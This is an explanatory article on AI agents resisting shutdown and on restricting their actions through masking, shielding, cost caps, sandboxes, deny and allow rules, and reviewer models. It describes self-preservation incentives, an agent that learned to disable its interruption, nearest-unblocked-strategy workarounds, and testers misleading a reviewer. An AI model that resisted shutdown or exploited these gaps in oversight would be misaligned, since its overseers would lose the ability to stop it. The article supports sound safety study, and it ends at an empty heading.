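# Barring an AI agent from blocking its own shutdown, and why the effects of such bans are hard to foresee

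## Why might an AI agent resist being switched off, and what would it mean to forbid it?

An off-switch is any mechanism by which people can stop a machine, such as a button, a typed command or a cut in power. An AI agent is a system that observes a situation and chooses actions to pursue a goal that people built or trained into it. Unlike with most machines, some of those actions may affect the off-switch. Shutdown resistance is behaviour by which an agent prevents or delays its own shutdown. One proposal for preventing it is action restriction, in which designers remove the troublesome actions from the set the agent can choose from. To do this, they must know which actions lead to a disabled switch, and what other effects the permitted actions and the ban itself will have.

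The hope of controlling a thinking machine by turning off its power is about as old as AI research. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) traces it to a 1951 radio address in which Alan Turing spoke of "turning off the power at strategic moments". Some safety plans still depend on people assessing whether a system has become dangerously capable and shutting it down if it has. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, points out that such a plan may come too late if the system can already prevent the shutdown by the time anyone notices the danger.

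### Agents, actions and rewards

Much of the work on this problem borrows its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error to collect as high a numerical score as it can. The standard model is the Markov decision process, which Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, set out as follows. At each moment the world is in some state, for example "the robot stands at the warehouse door". The agent picks an action from its action space, the set of actions open to it in that state. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and the agent receives a reward, which is simply a number. A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability with which the agent chooses action a in state s. The objective is the policy with the highest expected return:

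J(π) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

Here R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, a number at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. The examples below leave out γ and add up the rewards. Saying that an agent "prefers" one course of action means only that this course has the higher expected return.

The formula has no term for staying switched on. It has no term for obedience either, unless somebody writes one into the reward.

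### How a harmless goal can favour survival

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the best-known illustration in a 2016 essay for Scientific American, *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* Suppose a robot's only directive is to fetch coffee. It has a strong incentive to disable its off-switch, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. Nobody has to program a survival instinct into it. In his later book *Human Compatible*, Russell applied the same reasoning to curing cancer and calculating the digits of pi, and concluded that it holds for more or less any definite objective. Conitzer stresses the "more or less", because an agent whose goal is to be off has no such reason to survive. Conitzer explores giving agents that goal on purpose.

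Stephen Omohundro argued that even a robot that is otherwise indifferent between life and death must avoid death if death would keep it from its goal. Survival is then an instrumental goal, meaning one that is useful for reaching another goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite this argument in reply to some commentators, who had objected that a machine will not resist shutdown unless its makers explicitly program it to preserve itself. Instrumental convergence is the further claim that many different final goals make the same few instrumental goals useful. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) makes a strong version of this claim, that an agent maximising almost any utility function, or rule for scoring outcomes, has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown.

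To resist shutdown, an agent also needs the means. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) says MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, raises no such worry because it doesn't know that people could shut it down and has no way of stopping them. He lists things that agents with web access or robot limbs might do, including disabling the off-switch, making promises or threats, copying themselves to new servers and blocking access to the power source. Soares and colleagues add building new agents without a shutdown button. Anyone who wants to forbid shutdown resistance action by action has to start from a list like these, but both lists give only examples.

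In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) turned the argument into a small experiment. A gridworld is a board of cells, here at most ten by ten, on which the agent moves left, right, up or down. In their off-switch environment, a robot crosses a warehouse to a goal worth 50 points and loses a point at every time step. Its route runs through a narrow corridor where it often has to be off to avoid colliding with workers, so one cell there stops it with a probability of 50 per cent. A stopped robot stays where it is and keeps losing a point per step until the episode ends, after at most 100 steps. The robot can disable the interruption by stepping on a button elsewhere on the board, but this makes its path to the goal longer.

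The robot clearly earns more reward by using the button. If it ignores the button, it scores under 50 half the time and near minus 100 the other half. The designers still wanted the robot to leave the button alone, and they scored it on a separate measure that it could not observe. They trained two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. A2C learned to use the button. Rainbow did not, as theory had predicted, although this result depended on a small change to the code that governs what Rainbow learns from an interrupted step.

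Russell's coffee robot is "sufficiently intelligent" to understand that it will fail if it is off. The A2C agent, a small neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units, did not need to understand this. It received more reward in episodes where it had crossed the button, so training made it more likely to cross the button. The setting is tiny and the algorithms are old, so the experiment is a poor guide to how often larger systems behave this way. It does show that an incentive to disable an off-switch can shape a policy even when nobody, including the agent, has thought about survival.

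### A delivery robot

The following example is invented, with numbers small enough to check by hand. A robot earns 10 points for a delivery and pays 1 point for every step. The direct route takes 4 steps, so a completed delivery is worth 10 − 4 = 6. With probability one half, however, somebody stops the robot for good after 2 steps, and it ends with −2. The direct route is therefore worth

0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−2) = 2.

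A robot can take a 6-step detour over a button that disables the stop. It is then certain to make its delivery, so the detour is worth 10 − 6 = 4. A robot that maximises its expected reward takes the detour.

Unlike the gridworld robot, this one incurs no further penalty once it has stopped, so its only reason for disabling the stop is to avoid losing the delivery. If the stop comes with probability p, the direct route has an expected value of 6 − 8p, and the detour to disable the button is better only when p is above 25 per cent. Raising the value of the delivery to 100 lowers that threshold to about 2 per cent. The more value the agent assigns to a task, the smaller the risk of interruption that makes the detour worthwhile.

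### Deleting an action, and three weaker ways of saying no

Under the proposal, designers delete "step on the button" from the robot's action space. In Langlois and Everitt's formal version, a barred action gets probability zero and the remaining probabilities are scaled up so that they again sum to one. The delivery robot's best remaining choice is the direct route, worth 2, and people can still stop it. A robot on a grid disables the stop by moving "up" onto the button from the cell just below it. Moving "up" is harmless in most other cells, so the ban has to name situations as well as actions.

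Designers could also leave the button within reach but penalize the robot for tampering with it. A penalty of 3 reduces the detour's value from 4 to 1, below the direct route's 2, so the robot leaves the button alone. But the penalty may fail if the other numbers change. If the delivery is worth 20 instead of 10, the direct route is worth 7 and the detour 14, or 11 after the penalty, so the robot takes the detour anyway. The research agenda *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) explains that blocking an action can work better than discouraging it because larger rewards later on can make up for the negative one.

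Soares and colleagues object to penalties for a different reason. A penalty for deceiving the programmers applies only to what its definition of deception covers. If an agent still gains from the programmers' false beliefs, it has an incentive to search for a way to cause them that the definition misses. They consider this search a design fault, even if the agent never finds anything.

An instruction is also weaker because it leaves the forbidden action available. When somebody tells a language model not to interfere with a shutdown, the instruction becomes part of the situation the model responds to. It may greatly change what the model does, but only experiments can show how reliably a given model complies.

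Training an agent against an action changes its policy, making the action less probable wherever the training generalizes. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike and colleagues suggest teaching agents that disabling any interruption mechanism is bad, so that an agent would also avoid disabling a button it had never encountered. Deleting actions from the agent's options blocks only the actions on the list, but if the block works, the agent never executes them, however much reward they would bring. The paper notes that deletion also places an extra burden on people, who have to understand which actions can lead to unacceptable outcomes.

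### What a correctable agent would have to do

Leaving one button alone is a modest achievement. Soares and colleagues call an agent "corrigible" if it tolerates or assists outside correction, and they give four minimum conditions:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
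4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

Removing the delivery robot's button action meets part of the opening condition, because the robot can no longer disable the stop by that route. It might still mislead the person who decides whether to stop it, and a ban on misleading messages that look honest would be far harder to write than a ban on one cell of a grid. Removing actions can keep a robot from breaking a switch, but it gives the robot no reason to repair one. If the robot can set up a second robot, the same action has to be removed from that one too.

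Thornley works on a narrower goal, the shutdown problem. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The agent does not have to repair the button or accept changes to its own design.

The agent is barred from causing its shutdown button to be pressed because an agent that scores more by being off has a motive to get itself switched off. Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent might deliberately do harm to make its programmers press the button. The requirement that the agent be competent matters just as much. A robot that never leaves the depot doesn't resist shutdown, but it also delivers nothing, and Thornley worries that if safe agents are useless, developers may build useful ones that are not safe.

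Thornley models the agent as choosing among three actions. It can leave the button alone, in which case somebody presses it with probability g. It can try to prevent the pressing, which lowers the probability to f, or try to cause it, which raises the probability to h. For the delivery robot, g is one half, and the detour, which takes two extra steps, lowers the probability to zero. Thornley proves, under stated conditions, that an agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent the pressing. He also proves that agents patient enough to be useful will accept losses early on to influence the button later, and that more patient agents will accept larger losses.

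### Other goals may outweigh survival

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes how much arguments of this kind show. He reconstructs the argument from instrumental convergence as follows. For a wide range of goals and situations, an agent is more likely to reach its goal if it preserves itself. Agents with such goals are therefore likely to pursue self-preservation, and so to avoid shutdown. Thorstad objects that an agent may have many goals at once. Survival could help with one of them without serving the whole set, because the others may include respect for what people want.

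Suppose the delivery robot also loses 3 points whenever it acts against its operators' wish to keep the stop working. The detour is then worth 1 and the direct route 2, so the robot leaves the button alone even though none of its actions have been removed. The arithmetic is the same as for a penalty on using the button, but this goal would count equally against lying to the operator or jamming the signal, which the penalty doesn't cover. It is just as sensitive to the stakes, so if a delivery is worth 20, the robot goes over the button again. Thorstad concludes that nothing follows about resistance until someone specifies the goals and their weights, and the same reasoning applies to compliance.

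Thorstad makes a related argument against Thornley's theorem. One of the theorem's conditions is that the agent does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards. But an agent that cares about human preferences may generally prefer to stay on but prefer to shut down once somebody asks it to. Thorstad compares this to his dog, which would rather eat something it has found in the street but drops it when told to. The request is also evidence that something has gone wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalise this idea in a model of a robot that is unsure of its own goal.

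Thornley argues that nobody knows how to make agents that always do what people want, and that training them specifically not to tamper with shutdown buttons would be difficult. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall well short of perfect obedience and still stop when people urgently warn it of a catastrophe.

This reply works well against the claim Thorstad is attacking, which concerns agents that resist shutdown when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. It is weaker against the more ordinary claim that some systems resist shutdown in some situations. Thorstad expects no serious dispute that some leading systems already do so, given experiments with current models, or that some future systems will too unless developers intervene.

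The conditional claim also still holds. If an agent's goals give little or no weight to what its operators want, a shutdown is likely enough, and the switch is easy enough to disable, then disabling it serves the agent's goals better than leaving it alone. Whether a particular agent has such goals depends on its training, and Thornley observes that even the engineers who oversee such training have little idea what goes on inside the resulting systems.

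Deleting the actions that would disable the off button has an advantage over waiting for the philosophical argument to be settled, because the designers don't need to know what the robot values. Once the button is out of reach, a robot that values only deliveries will take the direct route, as will one that also respects its operators. However, the designers must identify every action, in every situation, that would disable the button.

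## How is an action taken away from an agent?

In a working system, removing "step on the button" from the delivery robot's list of actions requires hardware or software that blocks the action. Engineers can build this barrier into the machine's physical shape, the arithmetic that turns scores into choices, or a program that intercepts the agent's actions before they take effect. These barriers differ in how firmly they rule out an action and how much their designers need to know beforehand.

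### Keeping the switch out of reach

The firmest barrier is physical. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car. Its designers can fit an emergency off-switch and ensure that nothing the agent controls can damage the switch or stop people from using it. A machine acts on the world through its actuators, and driving software has only a few, such as the steering, the throttle and the brakes. The designers can check each one and confirm that it can't cut a wire behind the dashboard.

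If the switch cuts the power directly, instead of sending the driving software a command to stop, it works no matter what the software has learned. The designers still need to meet the second half of Holtman's requirement, that people can use the switch. A switch on the outside of the car may be safe from damage, but nobody can reach it while the car is moving.

This approach assumes that the list of actuators is complete and doesn't change. Holtman expects it to become hard to apply to agents that can build new actuators or take control of existing ones, which in his view include any sufficiently advanced agent with an internet connection. For example, a delivery robot without an arm can't cut a cable, but it may be able to message a repair robot that has one. In Holtman's mathematical model, the action space contains every command that the agent could send to any device that might ever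 exist. A command to a device that doesn't exist has no effect, but it can start to have one once the agent builds the device, even though the action space hasn't changed.

### Setting a score to minus infinity

Action masking puts the barrier inside the agent's own decision procedure. In many learned policies, a neural network gives each action a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

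P(action i) = e^(score of i) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all actions

If three actions have scores 2, 1 and 0, raising e (about 2.718) to each score gives 7.389, 2.718 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.107, gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. To mask the first action, a programmer overwrites its score with minus infinity before this calculation. Its power of e becomes 0, the sum falls to 3.718, and the probabilities become 0, 0.731 and 0.269. The probabilities of the two remaining actions stay in the same ratio, as in Langlois and Everitt's formal version of a barred action.

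Programmers usually set a forbidden action's score to a large negative number instead of minus infinity. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives the example of minus 100 million, which makes the action's probability "virtually zero". In ordinary computer arithmetic, the probability rounds to exactly zero. But if the mask covers every action, their scores are all equal and the agent picks among them with equal probability. Every situation therefore needs at least one permitted action, such as standing still.

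Masks are common in strategy games, where the rules make most possible commands invalid. Huang and Ontañón trained agents to gather resources in a simple strategy game, with one point for each harvest and another for each return to base. They compared masking with penalties of up to one point for every invalid command. The masked agents reached 40 points on maps of all four sizes. The penalised agents did so only on the smallest map, with the smallest penalty, and averaged one point or less on the larger maps. An invalid command in this game only wastes a turn, so the experiment compares how fast the agents learn, not how safe they are.

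Huang and Ontañón also removed the mask after training, and this part of the experiment matters more for off-switches. Without the mask, the agents' average score was 33.5 on the smallest map and 17.4 on the largest. On the largest map, they sent about 150 commands per game, out of at most 200, to places with no valid unit to command.

Training doesn't teach an agent to avoid a masked action. It raises the scores of actions that led to reward and lowers the scores of the available alternatives. Suppose four actions have equal scores, the third is masked, and the agent earns a reward by choosing the first. Training then pushes the four scores by amounts proportional to 0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33. The masked action gets no push, so the agent learns nothing about it. Designers who mask the delivery robot's button therefore have to leave the mask on for as long as the robot runs.

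A mask also has to fit the structure of the action space. On the largest map, a 24-by-24 grid, the game has about 3 billion conceivable commands, too many to score individually. The network instead scores eight components of a command separately, including which unit acts, what it does and in which direction. A mask on one component can stop a unit from acting, or stop all attacks. To stop only one particular unit from attacking, the programmer has to make the mask on what the unit does depend on which unit the agent has chosen. Huang and Ontañón masked only two components, for simplicity, so their agents could still issue some invalid commands.

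### Deriving the forbidden moves from a rule

With a mask, designers have to name the forbidden actions themselves. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues have a computer derive these actions from a rule about outcomes, and the resulting filter is called a shield.

Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and between 0 and 1 litres a second flow out. To limit wear, the valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds. The agent's job is to learn how to save energy, but the tank must never overflow or run dry. Alshiekh and colleagues write this rule in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. The symbol G means "at every moment", so the part about the water level reads:

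G(level > 0) and G(level < 100)

The shield then comes about as follows:

1. Software translates the rule into a diagram of states, some of which count as violations.
2. The designers describe what the environment can do, in this case the possible rates of inflow and outflow. They can leave out probabilities and anything irrelevant to the rule, such as the heater's energy use.
3. Software combines the two into a game. The environment chooses what the water level does, within the limits of the description, and the agent chooses the position of the valve. The tank game has 602 states.
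4. Software finds all the states from which the agent can avoid a violation forever, however the environment plays.
5. While the agent runs, the shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to another of these states.

The shield therefore forbids actions that could lead to a broken rule later. It forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, although 94 litres breaks no rule. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds and might let in 6 litres while nothing flows out, which would raise the level from 94 litres to 100. Likewise, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because if the valve closed at 3, the tank could be empty three seconds later.

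For the delivery robot, the rule would be G(the stop works). Suppose the warehouse floor is slippery, so that a move sometimes carries the robot one cell too far. Masking "up" in the cell just below the button is not enough, because the robot could slide onto the button from two cells away. A shield would also forbid the move from two cells away, even if nobody had thought of it, but only if the designers had included both the slippery floor and the effect of the button in their description of the warehouse.

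A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before each choice, or it can check each choice afterwards and replace an unsafe action with a safe one. Checking afterwards works even for an agent that has finished training and has no information about the shield. If the agent is still learning, its designers can punish it for the unsafe proposal or give the proposal the reward that the replacement earned. An agent that gets the replacement's reward never has to learn to avoid unsafe proposals, and Alshiekh and colleagues warn that punishment doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop making them either. The shield, like an action mask, therefore has to stay on after training.

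Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield prevents every violation and forbids only actions that could lead to one. Both results hold only while the environment behaves as the designers described. If a pipe bursts and the tank loses water faster than the description allows, this counts as a win for the agent in the game, and the proof no longer applies from then on. The rule must also refer to things the shield can observe. A sensor might detect whether the stop works, but detecting whether the robot has misled its operator would be much harder.

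### Capping the average

Masks and shields aim to prevent every violation. Designers can sometimes tolerate a few, for example if a robot occasionally scuffs a shelf. A constrained Markov decision process gives the agent a second number besides the reward, a cost, whenever something unwanted happens. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those that keep the expected total cost below a cap, d:

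maximise J(π) subject to E[C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + …] ≤ d

C₀, C₁ and so on are the costs at successive steps. Suppose disabling the stop has a cost of 1 for the delivery robot, and the cap d is 0.1. As before, the direct route is worth 2 points and the detour 4. The best policy under the cap takes the detour on one delivery in ten, for an expected return of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2. The robot uses its whole allowance because each detour earns 2 points more than the direct route.

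Raising the value of the delivery to 20 points made the fixed penalty of 3 too small to prevent the detour, but under the cap the rate stays at one detour in ten. The cap is in effect a penalty that adjusts to the gain from the detour. The penalty that exactly cancels that gain is 2 points for a 10-point delivery and 7 for a 20-point one.

However, the cap limits only an average. That works better for scuffed shelves than for off-switches, because people may need the switch during a delivery in which the robot has disabled it. If designers set the cap, d, to zero, the robot can meet it only by never disabling the stop, since costs here can't be negative. The cap then amounts to a ban. Even so, an agent that learns by trial and error which actions carry a cost has to take some of those actions before it can learn to avoid them.

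### Permission rules for agents that write commands

In coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, a language model writes each command as text rather than choosing from a list with a score for each command. A separate program then decides whether to run it. Anthropic and OpenAI place many of their restrictions in and around that program.

Users of Anthropic's Claude Code can write three types of rule. An allow rule lets a command run without approval, an ask rule requires approval first, and a deny rule blocks the command. The program checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. So if a user denies all commands that begin with "aws", which operate Amazon's cloud services, a narrower rule that allows one harmless "aws" command has no effect.

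A deny rule can cover a whole tool or only some uses of it. If a user denies the entire shell, the tool for giving text commands to the operating system, the program removes the shell from the information it passes to the model. This comes closest to deleting an action from the action space. If the user denies only commands that begin with "rm", which deletes files, the model still has the shell, but the program blocks those commands when the model attempts them. Unlike a written instruction, neither rule depends on the model's compliance, because the program enforces both.

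Rules like the one about "rm" match the text of a command, and Anthropic doesn't consider them a security boundary around the program they name. For limits that must hold however the agent words a command, it recommends a sandbox, whose restrictions the operating system enforces. By default, Anthropic's sandbox lets commands read most of the computer but change files only in the folder where the agent is working. Anthropic says these limits also apply to any programs that a command starts.

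OpenAI's Codex combines a sandbox, which determines what commands can do, with an approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop and ask. The sandbox has three main modes. In the most restrictive one, the agent can read files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In the middle one, it can also edit files and run routine commands within a project folder, called the workspace. The third, "danger-full-access", has no sandbox restrictions. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the usual default allows editing in the workspace and blocks network access. Some folders in the workspace stay read-only, including one for Codex's own settings, so the agent can't loosen its restrictions by editing those files.

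When an agent tries to exceed such limits, the program typically asks the user. Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 per cent according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so a high rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent submits for approval, which suggests they read plans more critically than single commands.

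Anthropic also tested whether people would refuse a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so people may guard their own files more carefully. Anthropic also published the result to justify moving away from manual approval.

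In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing these requests with a classifier, a model that judges whether to block each action, as the default for many subscribers. It blocked 89 per cent of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's commands but withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't influence its decision. Its default rules prohibit, among other things, attempts to disable logging or change the agent's permission settings. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the classifier missed 17 per cent.

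OpenAI uses a second agent as a reviewer in a similar way. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its use inside the company with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such a system to provide firm guarantees, since testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

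### Denylists and allowlists

A denylist forbids the actions on it and permits all others, while an allowlist permits only the actions on it. If designers knew the effects of every action, it wouldn't matter which list they wrote, because they could work out either one from the other. But if they overlook an action, a denylist permits it even if it is harmful, and an allowlist blocks it even if it is useful.

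Suppose a file called stop.sh contains the commands that shut an agent down. A denylist can protect it with a rule against editing stop.sh, but somebody has to think to add the rule. A sandbox that permits changes only in the project folder is an allowlist for places to write, and it protects stop.sh without naming it, as long as the file is stored elsewhere. Similarly, an agent restricted by a denylist can use a newly installed tool until somebody forbids it, while an allowlist excludes the tool until somebody adds it.

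To write a complete denylist, designers have to check every possible action for harm, while an allowlist requires them to check only the actions they intend to permit. For example, Anthropic exempts a short list of tools from the classifier, such as those for reading files and searching text, because they can't modify anything. Designers can write that list without knowing what the thousands of other possible commands would do.

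Broad entries can undo the advantage of an allowlist. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands. Many of these rules permit any command that begins with "python", and so any Python program, which Anthropic regards as practically the same as permitting every command. The classifier mode suspends rules that Anthropic knows to be this broad, although Anthropic concedes that "any list will inevitably be incomplete". In Codex, a user who sets up network rules starts with no permitted destinations and adds them individually. But a single asterisk permits every public address that the user hasn't denied, which turns the allowlist into a denylist.

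An allowlist makes an agent less useful. In the illustration from Trębacz and colleagues, manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times to stop 7 actions that the reviewer considered unacceptable. They report that such friction leads some users to switch to full access, where the sandbox blocks nothing. Anthropic reports that about a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. OpenAI's own network policy for Codex is a compromise that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

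How much an allowlist hinders an agent depends on how varied the agent's work is. A delivery robot that needs six corridors loses little if its designers permit only those six. A coding agent may need an unforeseen command several times an hour, so a strict allowlist is hard to keep in place.

| Method | What it guarantees | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Physical separation | The agent can't interfere with the switch, whatever policy it has learned | Every actuator that the agent has or could acquire |
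| Action masking | The agent never selects a masked action while the mask is on | Which actions to forbid in which situations |
| Shielding | The agent never breaks the rule, provided that the environment stays within the designers' description | A precise rule, and everything the environment might do that bears on it |
| Constrained decision process | The average cost stays below the cap, but single violations can occur | What counts as a cost, and how much of it is tolerable |
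| Denylist | The program blocks every command that matches the list | Every harmful action, in every form it can take |
| Allowlist, including a sandbox | The program or operating system blocks everything outside the list | Which actions are harmless, and which ones the work requires |
| Approval by a user or a second model | None, because the result depends on the reviewer's judgement | Which actions need a review |

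## Does removing the action remove the reason for it?

Once the designers have deleted the action "step on the button", the delivery robot can no longer disable its off-switch in that way. But disabling the off-switch is a result, which a machine may reach through many different actions or through a sequence of individually harmless ones.

Suppose a box stands on the warehouse floor, and the robot can push it along by driving into it. A box on the button presses it just as the robot would have. The route that includes pushing the box onto the button takes 7 steps and makes the delivery certain, so it is worth 10 − 7 = 3. The direct route is still worth 2, so a robot that maximises its expected reward pushes the box. The ban has lowered the robot's expected reward by 1 point, since the old detour was worth 4, but people still can't stop the robot.

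### How far the designers have to look

The designers could also forbid pushing the box onto the button, but there may be other routes that disable the stop. A route of n steps that is certain to disable it is worth 10 − n, which is more than the direct route when n is less than 8 and the same when n is 8. The bans protect the stop only if every remaining route that disables it takes at least 8 steps.

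This limit moves with the other numbers in the example. If a delivery is worth V points and somebody stops the robot with probability p, the direct route is worth V − 4 − p(V − 2). A disabling route of n steps is worth V − n, so the robot takes it when

n < 4 + p(V − 2).

The 4 is the length of the direct route. The rest, p(V − 2), is the average number of points the robot loses to a working stop, because a stopped robot ends with −2 instead of V − 4. In the original example this loss is 4 points, equal to the points lost on 4 extra steps. If a delivery is worth 20 points, the limit rises from 8 steps to 13, and at 100 points it rises to 53. A set of bans that was sufficient for low-value parcels can therefore fail for high-value ones, even though the warehouse, the robot and the list are unchanged.

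The limit also rises when people are more likely to stop the robot. If that probability is three quarters, any disabling route shorter than 10 steps is worth taking for a 10-point delivery. Designers therefore have to check longer routes for loopholes when people need to stop the robot more often.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, calls this pattern "nearest unblocked strategy". The page of that name on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, describes a decision rule that ranks a plan X highest. Programmers then add a penalty or other exclusion that they believe covers everything bad about X. The next-best plan may be the one most similar to X that the exclusion doesn't cover.

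The page's example is an imaginary AI with the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. Once it is more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for that, so it switches to cocaine. When they penalise the known drugs, it looks into inventing a new one. When they penalise forcing any psychoactive drug on anybody, it plans to build a separate machine to do so, then to pay people to do so, and later to run advertisements that persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. Each plan serves the same goal and falls just outside the latest definition of what is penalised.

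After each correction, the AI seems to behave well until it can think of more options. A successful test therefore shows only that the ban covers the options available during the test. If designers test the delivery robot in a warehouse without boxes, they will find that their ban on stepping on the button works, but they won't learn what the robot would do if it had boxes.

Arbital gives conditions under which the problem should recur. The AI has to choose actions by their consequences, or by some similar search, so that whatever favoured the blocked plan also favours similar plans. The domain has to be so rich that people can't be sure they have described all of those plans. And the AI must lack an exact criterion for what people value in that domain. Chess is too complicated for people to identify every good move, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody has to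 keep patching its criteria for good play.

People sometimes do this too. When a government outlaws a profitable practice, businesses often switch to a similar one that barely complies with the letter of the law. Arbital concedes that people obeying laws are a poor analogy for a mathematical algorithm, but the comparison shows that the pattern occurs outside thought experiments.

A commenter on the page largely accepts the argument but doubts that reasonable developers would build a system that maximises some quantity and then rule out bad solutions one at a time, because the design is so plainly unworkable. According to the reply, the disagreement is really about whether advanced agents will maximise anything over a rich space of options at all. Developers of coding agents do write denylists, as Claude Code's deny rules show. But nobody gives the language model in such an agent a single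 explicit quantity to maximise, so the practice doesn't settle the dispute. Experiments are needed to find out how closely such a model resembles the robot with the box.

### Looking for the incentive instead of the route

Listing routes is laborious, and a designer can easily miss one. Another approach is to ask whether the agent has any reason to affect the switch. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) answers such questions with causal influence diagrams, which have different kinds of nodes for the agent's decision, its utility (here the reward), and everything else. An arrow between two nodes means that the first directly influences the second, and the arrows may not form a loop. An arrow into the decision shows what the agent observes before it chooses.

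The delivery robot makes a decision at every step, but the choice of a whole policy can count as one decision, so "route" can be a single node. Its diagram contains two chains of arrows:

- route → state of the stop → whether the parcel arrives → reward
- route → number of steps → reward

A control incentive is an agent's reason to influence some part of the world in order to reach its goal. An agent may have one if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that part of the world, to its reward. The upper chain passes through the stop, so the robot may have a control incentive over the stop.

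*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who wants good test results and must decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects the results, so attendance meets the condition for a control incentive. Illness among the students also affects attendance, but the decision doesn't affect who falls ill. No path runs from the decision through illness to the results, so the lecturer has no control incentive over illness.

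Everitt and colleagues prove that no test based only on arrows can do better than this one. If the path is missing, there is no control incentive, whatever the numbers are. If the path is present, some set of numbers would create one, though the actual numbers may not. The diagram also can't show how strong an incentive is.

Deleting an action removes one of the values that the "route" node can take. It doesn't remove the arrow from the route to the stop, as long as the robot can still choose between a route that disables the stop and one that doesn't. To see what this means in numbers, one needs the exact definition. There is a control incentive over X if, for every optimal policy,

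E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U],

where U is the total reward and d is some alternative decision. In this imagined case, the agent carries out its best policy, and everything else follows from that policy, but X alone takes the value it would have had under d. For the robot, X is the state of the stop. Three versions of the warehouse give different results:

1. **The 7-step box route is available.** It is the robot's best route and is worth 3. The alternative is the direct route, which leaves the stop working. A robot that took the box route but could still be stopped halfway through would expect 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0.5. This differs from 3, so the robot has a control incentive.
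2. **The shortest disabling route takes 9 steps.** That route is worth only 1, so the robot takes the direct route, worth 2, and leaves the stop alone. But on the direct route with the stop disabled it would expect 6, so it still has a control incentive.
3. **No remaining route affects the stop.** The stop is in the same state whatever the robot chooses. The two sides of the formula are equal, and the control incentive has disappeared along with the arrow.

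In the second warehouse, the bans make the robot behave as its designers want, but it still has an incentive to disable the stop. It leaves the stop alone only because the route to disable it is too long. If the value of a delivery rises to 20, the 9-step route is worth 11 and the direct route 7, so the robot disables the stop. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intentions, which concern the reasons for which an agent chose its policy, from control incentives, which concern whether the best policies would gain or lose from control over something. When the delivery is worth 10, the robot has the incentive but not the intention. Both require a path from the decision through the outcome to the reward, so removing that path rules out both.

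Designers who want to remove the incentive by deleting actions must therefore keep deleting until all the remaining options affect the switch in the same way. They must also check what that shared effect is. If the only way out of the depot runs over the button, every route disables the stop, so the robot has no control incentive over the stop, but nobody can stop it.

The diagram is more useful for doubting a ban than for approving one. Designers can draw the arrow from the route to the stop if they know of just one route that affects it, but leaving the arrow out requires knowing that no route does, which takes the same complete knowledge as listing every route to forbid. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the causal relationships are known, although many of these follow directly from how people designed the agent and its objective.

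### What is left when the means are gone

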